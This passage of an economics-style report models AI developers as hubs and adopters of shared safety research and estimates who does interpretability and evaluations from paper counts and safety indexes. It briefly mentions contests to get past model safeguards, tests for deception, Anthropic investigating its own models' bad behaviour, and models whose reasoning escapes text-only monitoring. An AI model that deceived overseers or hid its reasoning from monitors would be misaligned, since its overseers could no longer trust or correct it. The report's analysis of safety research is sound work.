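In one example, c = 1 and k = 0.3. Two hubs with stand-alone levels of 1 do 0.37 and 0.33 units, and three other players do 0.1 each, which again makes one unit in total. The player that values research least would do only 0.09 units alone. Here it does none, but it links to the larger hub at a strength of 0.37 and gets about 0.14 units. Free riding increases the amount of research that players like this one can use.

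These results require the cost of a link to be proportional to its strength. If every link also has a fixed cost, a player can again do better by doing a little research than by forming another link. Kinateder and Merlino show that a small enough fixed cost does not change an existing strict equilibrium. But for AI developers, the fixed cost of fitting even one borrowed test to their own systems could be large.

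### Assumptions that may not hold for companies

The law of the few assumes that one side alone decides on a link and pays for it, that no developer refuses to share its research or charges for it, and that outside research can fully replace a developer's own. Companies might not satisfy these assumptions.

Galeotti and Goyal also considered a version in which both sides must agree to a link and each pays half of k. Hubs then have no reason to accept adopters, because each one costs them k/2 and offers nothing in return. Every developer has to do at least k/(2c) units, and equal division becomes possible. With k = 0.3, ten developers could each have four partners and do 0.2 units, with no hubs or adopters. Total research would be two units instead of one.

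Sadler and Golub's *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) reaches a compatible result for a broad class of games in which links need mutual consent. If active players make attractive partners but having more partners reduces the gain from being active, players form overlapping groups whose members behave alike. Safety research seems to fit these conditions at least roughly. If links between developers need consent and nobody pays for it, a funder should expect clubs of similar developers rather than one developer that supplies everyone.

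Anyone can use a published test, so many links between AI developers need no consent, but these links usually benefit only the user. Kinateder and Merlino's 2022 article includes a version with one-way links, which still produces a core and a periphery. However, the hubs may no longer be the developers that want the most research. In their example, two players with stand-alone levels of 0.8 are the hubs and do 0.4 units each, while two players with stand-alone levels of 1 use all 0.8 of those units and add 0.2 each.

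A company can also decide not to publish. In *Strategic formation of collaborative networks* (2021), producers rather than users choose the links, and a producer's cost of effort depends on how many others it shares with. The basic model leaves out this kind of cost, which a developer would face if it had to support every outside user of its tests.

Hubs can form again if developers can pay for links, even when links need consent. In Galeotti and Goyal's version with transfers, each player can offer or demand money for a link, and the link forms if the offers, minus any demand, cover the linking cost k. A core-periphery network is an equilibrium in which adopters pay the whole linking cost plus a fee to the hub. With a single hub and k = 0.6, a link saves an adopter 1 unit of cost, so the fee can be anything below 0.4. If nine adopters paid 0.2 each, the hub would collect 1.8 for research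 that cost it 1.

But equal division among partners is also an equilibrium with transfers, and Galeotti and Goyal leave open which of the two equilibria is more robust. The fees don't increase research, because they don't depend on how much research the hub does. Kinateder and Merlino's 2017 article extends the positive result to players who differ, showing that every network that can arise in strict equilibrium with one-sided links can also arise with consent and transfers.

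Letting players negotiate over links and effort together could change the outcome more. Cho (2010) studied this case in *Endogenous formation of networks for local public goods*. In the allocations that no group of players could improve on by making its own deal, at most one player contributes less than the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of the law of the few.

Perfect substitution may be the least realistic assumption of the four. Two companies' tests for the same danger can cover different cases, and a developer may want both. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Production and Network Formation Games with Content Heterogeneity*, put a taste for variety into Galeotti and Goyal's model by letting the benefit depend on

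(xᵢ^ρ + Σ xⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the sum covers everyone linked to player i and ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1, this is ordinary addition and the original model returns. For any lower value, everyone does some research, a star cannot be a strict equilibrium, and the share of large producers does not fall to zero as the group grows. The formula is partly responsible for the first of these results, because it makes the first small amount of a player's own work extremely valuable.

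Differences between developers can offset some of this. Kinateder and Merlino found in 2017 that when players differ, strict equilibria survive small departures from perfect substitution, whereas among identical players even a tiny departure can destroy them. To see why, suppose the benefit is logarithmic, the substitution rate is θ, and each unit of research costs the hub c₁ and everyone else 1. The hub does 1/c₁ units, and adopters get θ/c₁ from it. They do nothing themselves if this is at least 1, that is, if c₁ is no higher than θ. The hub's cost must therefore be at least 10 percent below the others' at θ = 0.9, and at least 50 percent below at θ = 0.5.

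Research by one company may even encourage research by another. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) examines how 1,150 firms in a research collaboration network respond to tax incentives, and finds that central firms amplify strategic complementarities, where more effort by one firm gives its partners a reason to do more. If safety research works the same way, a stronger hub would lead its partners to do more research of their own. However, the study covers commercial research in general, and companies that cooperate on a product may have less opportunity to free ride than companies that use a published safety test. In *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (2025), a theoretical model of research networks, every firm does some research in the only equilibrium if research costs are high enough.

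## Splitting evaluations and interpretability between developers

A model with one public good cannot explain why one developer would concentrate on evaluations and another on interpretability. In Allmis and Merlino's model, each player can produce two local public goods, and players differ in how much they want of each. Their examples are scientists and social media users, and the 2026 revision of their paper is titled *A Model of Polarization on Social Media*. This report applies the model to AI developers and treats the two goods as kinds of safety research, which Allmis and Merlino do not do.

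### Two goods and a taste for each

Let x be interpretability and y evaluations. Each developer has a taste t, the weight from 0 to 1 that it puts on interpretability, and the remaining weight of 1 − t goes to evaluations. The payoff of developer i is

payoffᵢ = tᵢ·f(Xᵢ) + (1 − tᵢ)·f(Yᵢ) − c·(xᵢ + yᵢ) − k·ℓᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the amounts of interpretability and evaluation research that developer i does itself, so y no longer means outside research, as it did in the model with one good. Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the total amounts that developer i can use, which combine its own research with that of every developer it links to. Each link costs k and gives access to both kinds of research, but in one direction only.

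With a logarithmic benefit and c = 1, a developer without links chooses its units of interpretability, x, to maximise t·ln(x) − x, which gives x = t. The same calculation gives 1 − t units of evaluations. Every developer therefore has a stand-alone level of one unit in total, and its taste, t, only determines how it divides that unit. Even a specialist may well work on both.

### Hubs that work separately and hubs that share

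Allmis and Merlino find two forms of equilibrium. In an independent equilibrium, the hubs link to no one. A collaborative equilibrium has exactly two hubs, and each uses the other's research. If only one does, the equilibrium is partly collaborative.

Two hubs with tastes of 0.1 and 0.9 show how the linking cost k determines which of these forms arises. Without a link, the first does 0.1 units of interpretability and 0.9 of evaluations, and the second does the reverse. If the first links to the second, it can stop its interpretability research and do 0.1 units less of evaluations, which saves 0.2. It also has access to 0.9 units of interpretability instead of 0.1, which is worth 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. The link is worth about 0.42 in total, so if k is higher than that, neither hub links to the other.

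Without links, each hub does some evaluations and some interpretability. If k is a little below 0.42, the first hub links to the second and does only 0.8 units of evaluations. A link back would then be worth about 0.31 to the second hub, so it forms one only if k is below that. When both hubs link, the first does 0.9 units of evaluations and no interpretability, and the second does 0.9 units of interpretability and no evaluations.

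Hubs with tastes of exactly 0 and 1 are an exception. Neither benefits from what the other produces, so they stay independent however low the linking cost is.

A group of hubs that all share with each other can have at most two members. Developers with different tastes want different amounts of interpretability, so the total they share can't be the right amount for more than one of them, and only the one that wants the most does any. By the same reasoning, only the developer with the lowest taste for interpretability does evaluations. Similarly, in the one-good model, a small cost advantage meant there could be only one hub.

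Independent equilibria can have more than two hubs, but not many more. If the tastes of two specialists differ by d, a link would let either of them do at least 1 − d fewer units of research. They stay unlinked only if this reduction is less than k, so their tastes must differ by more than 1 − k. With k = 0.9, that allows at most ten hubs. Counting the benefit of the extra research that comes with a link lowers the limit to three. This limit doesn't depend on the number of developers, so it would be the same for a thousand. Allmis and Merlino show more generally that the share of hubs goes to zero as the group grows.

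A high linking cost reduces the number of hubs in Galeotti and Goyal's model, but it can increase the number here because it keeps developers with moderate tastes from relying on those with extreme tastes. With the logarithmic benefit, three independent hubs are possible only if k is above about 0.847.

### An example with six developers

Suppose six developers, A to F, have tastes of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A cares only about evaluations and F only about interpretability, so the term with zero weight drops out of each one's payoff. If both work alone, A does one unit of evaluations and F does one unit of interpretability.

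A developer with taste t that does its own interpretability research gets t·ln(t) − t from it. If it links to F instead, it has a full unit to use and does none itself, so this part of its payoff is t·ln(1), which is zero. The link is therefore worth

t − t·ln(t) = t(1 − ln t)

The first term, t, is the cost of the research the developer no longer does. The rest is the benefit of having one unit rather than t. For D, with a taste of 0.5, the two parts are 0.5 and about 0.35. The value of a link to A is given by the same expression with 1 − t in place of t.

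| Developer | Taste | Value of a link to A | Value of a link to F | Own research at k = 0.9 | Link at k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0 | 1 evaluations | None |
| B | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.2 interpretability | To A |
| C | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.45 interpretability, 0.55 evaluations | None |
| D | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 interpretability | To C |
| E | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.2 evaluations | To F |
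| F | 1 | 0 | – | 1 interpretability | None |

At k = 0.9, B links to A and E links to F, but neither C nor D finds a link to A or F worthwhile. C does its own research, and D links to C because C's mixture is so close to what D wants that the link is worth about 0.998 units to D. The hubs are therefore A, C and F. D could equally well be the middle hub, with C linking to it, because the two developers are so similar.

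All six developers do some research in this equilibrium, so counting those with an active team would not reveal the hubs. The adopters' own research is also a poor guide to their tastes. B cares four times as much about evaluations as about interpretability, but it gets all its evaluations from A and does only interpretability itself, so someone judging by its publications would think it cares more about interpretability.

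At k = 0.5, every link to A or F in the table is worth making for B, C, D and E, the four developers in between. A does one unit of evaluations, F does one unit of interpretability, and the other four link to both and do no research themselves. When there was only one good, free riding left each developer with the amount of research it would have done alone. Here those four developers each have two units to use instead of one. But F still does no evaluations and uses nobody else's, because it puts no weight on them. Third parties at risk from F's models would presumably want F to run A's tests even though F sees no benefit.

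A and F are not certain to become the hubs, however, even though they have the strongest tastes. Another equilibrium at k = 0.5 is partly collaborative, with B and E as the hubs:

- E links to nobody and does 0.8 units of interpretability and 0.2 of evaluations.
- B links to E and does 0.6 units of evaluations.
- C and D link to both hubs and do nothing.
- A links to B and adds 0.4 units of evaluations.
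- F links to E and adds 0.2 units of interpretability.

Because A can rely on B, it does too little for a link to it to be worth 0.5, so nobody links to it. Total welfare is about −6.87, compared with −6 when A and F are the hubs. The developer that cares most about evaluations can therefore end up adopting another developer's evaluations, which leaves the developers as a group worse off.

If no developer has an extreme taste, one hub can be enough. Suppose A and F leave the industry and k is 0.4. In one equilibrium, D does 0.5 units each of evaluations and interpretability, and the other three developers link to it. B adds 0.3 units of evaluations, E adds 0.3 units of interpretability and C adds 0.05 units of evaluations. None of these additions is large enough to attract a link. A division of labour by topic therefore depends on some developers caring much more about one topic than the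 other. Tastes of exactly 0 and 1 are probably too extreme for real companies.

### Why cheaper sharing can lower welfare

In one of Allmis and Merlino's numerical examples, raising the cost k from 0.676 to 0.677 adds a third hub and increases welfare from 4.32 to 4.35. The example with six developers can show how developers gain from a higher cost, although the change happens at a different value of k.

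| Linking cost | Hubs | Total research | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | None | 6 | −8.38 |
| 0.9 | A, C and F | 3.45 | −8.13 |
| 0.847 | A, D and F | 3.45 | −7.97 |
| 0.846 | A and F | 2.85 | −8.08 |
| 0.5 | A and F | 2 | −6 |

At k = 0.847, D is almost indifferent between doing its own research and linking to A and F. It does half a unit of each kind of research itself, and C links to it. When k falls to 0.846, linking becomes slightly better for D, so it stops its research and relies on A and F. D's own payoff hardly changes, but C loses a hub whose research suited it very well. C now links to A instead and does 0.45 units of interpretability itself, which leaves it worse off by about 0.12. The other developers gain only 0.001 for each link they maintain, far too little to make up for C's loss.

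D ignores this loss because nobody pays it to be a hub. In the fixed network, a new link between two hubs caused a similar loss, but here a slightly lower price is enough to cause it.

A funder could cause the same problem by paying part of the cost of adopting other companies' research. If the linking cost k started at 0.847, it would have to fall to about 0.82 before total welfare recovered. A large enough reduction clearly helps the developers, since welfare is −6 at k = 0.5. A small subsidy could do harm if it led a useful hub to stop working without making links much cheaper for everyone else.

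Welfare here again excludes the public. After D stops, it can use a full unit of each kind of research instead of half a unit. C can use a full unit of evaluations instead of 0.55, and its interpretability falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. If more usable research makes a company's models safer, third parties might gain from the change even though it lowers the developers' welfare by 0.11. The fall in total research, from 3.45 units to 2.85, would suggest the opposite.

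Allmis and Merlino find that neither polarization nor welfare moves in a single direction as the linking cost falls. They also find that whom to subsidise depends on the size of the budget.

The most efficient arrangement is a star, as in Galeotti and Goyal's model, with one developer as the hub doing both kinds of research for everyone. For the six developers, the best amounts are 2.95 units of interpretability and 3.05 of evaluations, the sums of their weights on each topic. At k = 0.5, this would raise welfare from −6 to about −1.91. With equal costs, any of the six could be the hub, even A, which doesn't care about interpretability. But no developer would do six units of research for the others without payment.

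In the model, one hub is best because a second would require more links without adding any benefit. Real research teams may gain from concentrating on one topic, or find it hard to hire enough people for both. Either would be a reason to have two hubs, but the model includes neither, so seeing developers split the topics does not show that the split is efficient.

### What changes under other assumptions

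Allmis and Merlino extend the model to two-way benefits, links that vary in strength, research that loses value when it is shared, complementarities, indirect spillovers and differences in cost. We can use the six-developer case to work out which results depend on the simpler assumptions.

If both ends of a link can use each other's research, the middle hub at k = 0.9 is no longer part of an equilibrium. Suppose D links to C and does 0.05 units of interpretability. C uses those units and cuts its own interpretability research by the same amount, so D does more to make up for it. This continues until D does all the interpretability for the two of them and C does all the evaluations. The link is then worth only about 0.55 to D, so D drops it, and both go back to working alone. Once C is doing both kinds of research again, D wants to link to it, and the cycle restarts. At k = 0.5, however, A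 and F remain the hubs, because their adopters do no research that A and F could use.

Two-way links have a better effect in a fixed network, where *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* proves that making one-way links two-way preserves every specialized equilibrium and raises equilibrium welfare. The proof does not carry over to developers that pay for their links, because the benefit to C makes the link too expensive for D. One-way links are probably the better assumption for published research. They also remove the chain reaction that made a working centre unstable in the fixed star, because a hub never receives the small amounts of research its adopters carry out.

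**Links of variable strength.** If developers can form partial links, the third hub and the fall in welfare both disappear. At k = 0.9, C can get a unit of either kind of research through a link for 0.9, rather than the 1 it would cost to produce. It links to F at a strength of 0.5 and to A at about 0.61. These links cost 1 in total, the same as producing one unit itself, but give it 1.11 units. D does much the same, so A and F do all the research for every k below 1. A lower linking cost then always helps the adopters and never causes a hub to stop doing research.

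These results, like those for variable links in Kinateder and Merlino's one-good model, hold only if a link's cost is proportional to its strength. If most of the cost is fixed, the original version of the model is more accurate.

**Research that loses value when shared.** With one good, a substitution rate θ below one was very damaging because adopters then wanted to do some research themselves. Different tastes provide some protection against this. At k = 0.5, F does a full unit of interpretability, but even E wants only 0.8. If θ is 0.9, E receives 0.9 units and has no reason to do any, so all four adopters still do nothing. Allmis and Merlino's proof that their equilibria are robust relies on Kinateder and Merlino's 2017 article, where differences between players gave similar protection.

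Developers drop links that replace too little research. At θ = 0.8, B's link to F is worth about 0.48, so B drops it and does 0.2 units of interpretability itself. E likewise drops its link to A. At θ = 0.5, a link replaces at most half a unit of research and costs as much as that half unit, so no developer gains from linking and all six may as well work alone. With this benefit function, no developer forms a link if k is greater than θ. Estimating the linking cost is therefore of little use without also estimating how much research a link replaces.

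The model assumes that interpretability doesn't affect the value of evaluations. If better interpretability made evaluations more informative, A would have a reason to link to F even though A doesn't value interpretability for its own sake. If A's gain from the link exceeded k, A and F would no longer be independent hubs.

The opposite case, in which interpretability replaces some evaluations, follows from Lee and colleagues' argument that rigorous interpretation is itself a form of evaluation. Suppose each unit of interpretability also counts as 0.6 units of evaluations, and k is 0.5. A now links to F and cuts its own evaluations to 0.4 units. That is too little to justify the other developers' links to A, since they also get 0.6 units' worth from F. They drop those links, and F becomes the only hub. A and B still do 0.4 and 0.2 units of evaluations, respectively, for their own use. The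 two-hub result therefore requires the goods to be fairly distinct, since a modest overlap could remove the evaluations hub.

If spillovers are indirect, so that research can travel through one developer to another, a connector can again have more links than the hubs. At k = 0.5, B could link to A and F, while C, D and E each link only to B and get both kinds of research through it. Three developers then link to B, although it does no research, and only B links to A and F. Welfare rises from −6 to −4.5 because the developers need five links instead of eight.

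**Differences in cost.** A developer with a lower unit cost can become a hub for both goods even if its tastes are moderate. Suppose D's cost is 0.9 per unit, everyone else's is 1, and k is 0.5. In one equilibrium, D is the only hub and does about 0.56 units of each kind. A adds 0.44 units of evaluations, F adds 0.44 units of interpretability, and B and E each add 0.24 units of the kind they prefer. In another equilibrium, A and F are still the two hubs, D links to both, and its cost advantage goes unused.

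Which equilibrium is better depends on the size of D's cost advantage. With D as the hub, welfare is about −6.65 if D's cost is 0.9, which is worse than the −6 that the developers get from A and F. If D's cost is 0.6, it does 0.83 units of each kind of research and welfare rises to about −4.56. A funder that backs the developers with the strongest interest in each topic could therefore overlook a better candidate that has no strong preference but does both kinds of research at low cost.

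## Counting which developers do which safety research

The six-developer example gave every developer's taste in advance. For real companies, a funder has to estimate both their tastes and how much research of each kind they do. Companies publish neither, so most estimates start by counting their papers.

### From papers to contributions and tastes

A developer's share of the papers on a topic is the simplest estimate of its contribution. The share gives only relative amounts, because nobody knows how many papers correspond to one stand-alone level.

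Tastes are harder to estimate. With the logarithmic benefit, a developer without links devotes exactly the share t of its research to interpretability, so its research reveals its taste. But an adopter's own research can give a wrong estimate, as developer B's did.

A better estimate of an adopter's taste is the share of interpretability in all the research it uses, whoever did the work. When a link cost 0.9, B used 0.2 units of interpretability and one unit of evaluations, which gives an estimate of 0.17, close to its taste of 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.83 for E, whose taste was 0.8, and 0.48 for D, whose taste was 0.5. For a real company, this means counting its own work plus the outside tests it runs and the outside methods it applies.

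The method fails when the linking cost is low. At a linking cost of 0.5, B, C, D and E all used one unit of each kind, so all four would appear to have a taste of 0.5. A funder would then learn more from what each company worked on before good outside research became available.

### The 2024 review

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

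| Area | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training models on people's judgements, including of work that is hard to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
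| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing a model's tendency to seek power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Making models report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | New kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Building small models that misbehave in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
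| Control | Keeping a model from doing harm even if it wants to | 0 | 0% |

Interpretability papers outnumbered evaluation papers 19 to 9. If the three companies were a single developer without links, its taste would be 19/28, or about 0.68. This estimate is probably too high, because companies report many of their evaluation results in the documentation for a new model instead of a paper.

Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but their total is 19, perhaps because they corrected the dataset after a coding error left out relevant papers. Even if Anthropic wrote neither of the two extra papers, it wrote 63 percent of the total. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's lead may come from its particular values and history more than from incentives that all AI companies share. In the model, that would be a high value of t.

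They also expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought control had better prospects, provided outside researchers showed it was promising. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine AI companies, OpenAI now has a team for safety oversight and control. Anthropic and OpenAI also mentor outside researchers on control and on model organisms. The forecast was roughly right about control but too pessimistic about model organisms. If a funder pays for work in a neglected area, companies may move into it within two years.

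### The count up to May 2026

The index contains a more recent count of papers. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the underlying list up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, his project tracking what AI companies do about safety. The Future of Life Institute then extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out research on capabilities, papers on hallucinations and the documentation for new models. The table's last column gives the index's grade, from A+ to F, for how well each company tests its models for risks.

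| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | C+ |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
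| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

Three companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers (90 percent), and four companies wrote none. Economists often summarise such shares as the number of equal-sized producers that would be just as concentrated (the inverse of the Herfindahl index). Here that number is about 3.5.

The yearly figures allow a rough test for free riding. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's count rose from 11 papers to 20, while the combined count for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell from 28 to 19. The rise and the fall are both nine, as they would be if one company's research fully replaced another's, but this is probably a coincidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all published more in 2024 than in 2023. In the first five months of 2026, the other three together published at a rate of 36 papers a year, although Anthropic kept up almost the same pace as in 2025. The people compiling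 the list also changed in the middle of 2025, and they may not have applied the criteria in the same way.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition that includes the safety and reliability of AI products already in use. It counts 383 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, and 795 from six American universities. Counting only developers therefore leaves out many possible hubs. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. Citations are somewhat better evidence of links than paper counts, since they at least show that other researchers knew of the work.

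### What a count of papers misses

Companies don't publish all of their research. In the model, unpublished research benefits only the developer that does it. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing safety research can help competitors build better models or attackers get around safeguards. They consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish and robustness especially likely to stay secret, so a count of papers probably overstates interpretability's share of safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies and universities in their sample published less in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, its safety papers could have declined since 2023 because it is sharing less research, rather than doing less.

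Papers are also a poor measure of effort. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the total is about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

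In 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published 29 of the papers in the index, and OpenAI published nine. That is about 0.17 papers per safety employee at the first two companies and 0.05 at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may spend more time on its products, or the staff column may count different jobs at different companies, since Mentat notes that it doesn't define safety work. A funder would rank OpenAI third by number of papers but first by number of safety staff.

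Rules for including papers can change the results too. Delaney and colleagues missed "Melting Pot", Google DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, partly because the title contained none of their search terms. Their rule about first authors also excludes papers that outside researchers led with a company's help. OpenAI now publishes work in progress on a separate alignment blog, and much of it may never become a paper.

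Counting citations instead of papers makes the result depend on a few highly cited papers. Strauss and colleagues used data that lacked OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's other papers on generative AI had fewer than 18,000 combined, so including the missing paper would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

### Who produces interpretability research

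Anthropic was the largest producer in the 2024 review, and Google DeepMind has since become a major supplier of tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which is built for its Gemma models, which anyone can download. Also in 2025, Anthropic released code for tracing the internal steps a model takes to produce its output.

A hub doesn't have to be an AI developer. Goodfire, for example, is a startup that specialises in interpretability. OpenAI has its own teams for mechanistic interpretability and for interpreting the reasoning that models write out, but it has also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A partnership would resemble a link that OpenAI pays for. An acquisition could remove the links between Goodfire and OpenAI's competitors,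 if Goodfire stopped working for them.

Companies that publish no interpretability research may still make it easier for others to do. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have only four papers in the index between them, but they let people download their models, so outside researchers can examine the internals. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training. The public-goods model has no separate term for this help. The closest equivalent is a lower contribution cost c for others, which would lead them to do more research instead of less.

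The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards more practical problems. Google DeepMind's team has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, looking for work it is better placed to do than others are. This is also a division of labour, but it results from differences in ability rather than taste.

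Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring models and finding out why they misbehave. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate bad behavior by its own models. Other companies can probably use the methods from such an investigation, but its findings are less useful to them than a general discovery about how models work. Anthropic could therefore do as much interpretability research as before while producing less that other companies can use.

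### Who produces evaluations

Independent organisations write many of the tests that developers use. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes tests, runs them on leading companies' models and maintains Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Apollo Research concentrates on tests for deception. Transluce builds tools for analysing records of how models behave, and Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards.

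None of these organisations has its own leading model to make safe, so they don't gain from research in the way the payoff formula assumes. They do the research because donors, customers or governments pay for it. This may make them more dependable hubs than developers, since they have less reason to stop when a developer starts writing similar tests.

Developers also release tests. Anthropic has published Petri, a program in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. OpenAI has published evaluations of how well people or other AI systems can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It also uses outside testers, and told the Future of Life Institute that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio have published their own findings. But OpenAI has its own teams for testing dangerous capabilities and alignment, so it hasn't left evaluations to others.

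Developers that only use other people's tests are harder to identify. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks. A company could carry out such a policy mostly with borrowed tests, so we can't infer from this count how many companies write their own tests. Meta may be the large company closest to being an adopter. It had only one paper in the index for 2025, but it has published a safety framework and gave outside evaluators early access to its Muse Spark model. However, Meta also has its own testing and alignment team.

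### Private reasons to do the research

Safety research can bring a company benefits besides a safer model. Their effect on free riding depends on whether the company gets them from having the research or only from doing it.

Suppose a company's benefit is v times the logarithm of all the research it can use, and it earns an extra reward b for every unit that it does itself. Its stand-alone level is then

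v / (c − b)

If evaluations also make a company's products more reliable, v is higher. With v = 1.5, c = 1 and b = 0, the stand-alone level rises from 1 unit to 1.5. But borrowed research makes products more reliable too, so a link to a hub that does 1.5 units is now worth 1.5, compared with 1 before.

A company gets the reward b only from its own research. With v = 1 and b = 0.2, its stand-alone level is 1.25 units, so it will do 0.25 units itself even if it is linked to a hub that does one unit.

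A law or a practical need might also require every company to do some research itself. If the minimum is 0.2 units, a company linked to a hub that does one unit does 0.8 units less research itself and can use 1.2 units instead of 1. The link is still worth about 0.98 to it. Such a company would have its own research team but still rely on the hub for most of the research it uses.

Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of research helps a company's reputation, its compliance with regulations and the usefulness of its products. The table adapts their analysis to the model and lists hiring separately.

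| Reason | Interpretability | Evaluations | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better products | Understanding a model may help in designing the next one | Testing a model's limits can reveal how to make it more capable | Higher v, plus a minimum for work on the company's own model |
| Legal duties | Some governments are considering rules that AI decisions be explainable | The EU requires evaluations of general-purpose AI | Higher v if borrowed research satisfies the law, otherwise a minimum |
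| Reputation | Few customers notice it | Passing a test helps, but failing one hurts | Higher v, especially for tests by outsiders |
| Hiring | Good papers attract technical staff | A general reputation for safety attracts staff | A reward b for published work |

Hiring gives a company a reason to do its own interpretability research even when it could use someone else's. A good reputation for testing, by contrast, may depend on outside evaluators, because customers have little reason to trust a test the company wrote for itself. OpenAI has the highest mark for risk assessment in the index partly because it works with various external testers.

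Interpretability may also become necessary for good evaluations. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios. Hubinger expects auditors to need new techniques, including some based on interpretability. If Hubinger is right, a company that cares mainly about evaluations will also have a higher stand-alone level for interpretability.

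Legal duties have a less certain effect, because they increase the demand for evaluations but not necessarily for rigorous ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may want to develop evaluations themselves so that their models pass more easily. A company choosing among other people's tests has the same reason to pick an easy one. The public-goods model doesn't account for this, because a unit of easy tests counts as much as a unit of difficult ones.

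### Hubs, adopters and companies that do neither

The law of the few is partly correct for published research, since three companies write most of the papers. But they haven't divided the topics between them. Anthropic and OpenAI each have an interpretability team and an evaluations team, and Google DeepMind has an interpretability team and tests its models under its own safety framework. The model can explain this overlap if outside research only partly replaces a company's own, or if companies gain enough from doing their own work.

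The remaining companies are less clearly adopters. In the model, an adopter can use at least as much research as it would have done alone. If all the companies valued research about equally, those that publish nothing should therefore test their models about as well as the hubs do. The grades in the index suggest they don't. The three largest producers each received a C+ for risk assessment, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral received an F and xAI a D−. Secrecy may account for some of this gap, because the index relies on public documents and a survey, and of these four companies, only Z.ai answered the latest survey.

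Company size doesn't explain the pattern well either. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued xAI at about $250 billion, but the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. If xAI counts as a frontier lab, this also casts doubt on the Axios claim that every such lab has a team studying its own AI.

Some companies may value safety research little. Suppose v is 0.1 for one company and 1 for the others. Alone, this company would do only 0.1 units of research. A link to a hub that does one unit would be worth 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 0.33, to it. If links cost 0.5, the company would publish almost nothing and use nobody else's research. It would start using the hub's work only if a link cost less than 0.33.

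## Estimating what a link costs and how much work it replaces

AI companies report neither the linking cost k nor the substitution rate θ, so anyone applying the model has to estimate both.

### What goes into the linking cost

In the model, k is the cost of a link as a fraction of the cost of a stand-alone research programme. If a company would need 100 staff-months a year to do all its own evaluations, and getting access to another company's tests takes 30, then k is 0.3. This excludes the time spent running those tests afterwards. The company would have had to run its own tests too, so that time is work the link doesn't replace, and θ already accounts for it.

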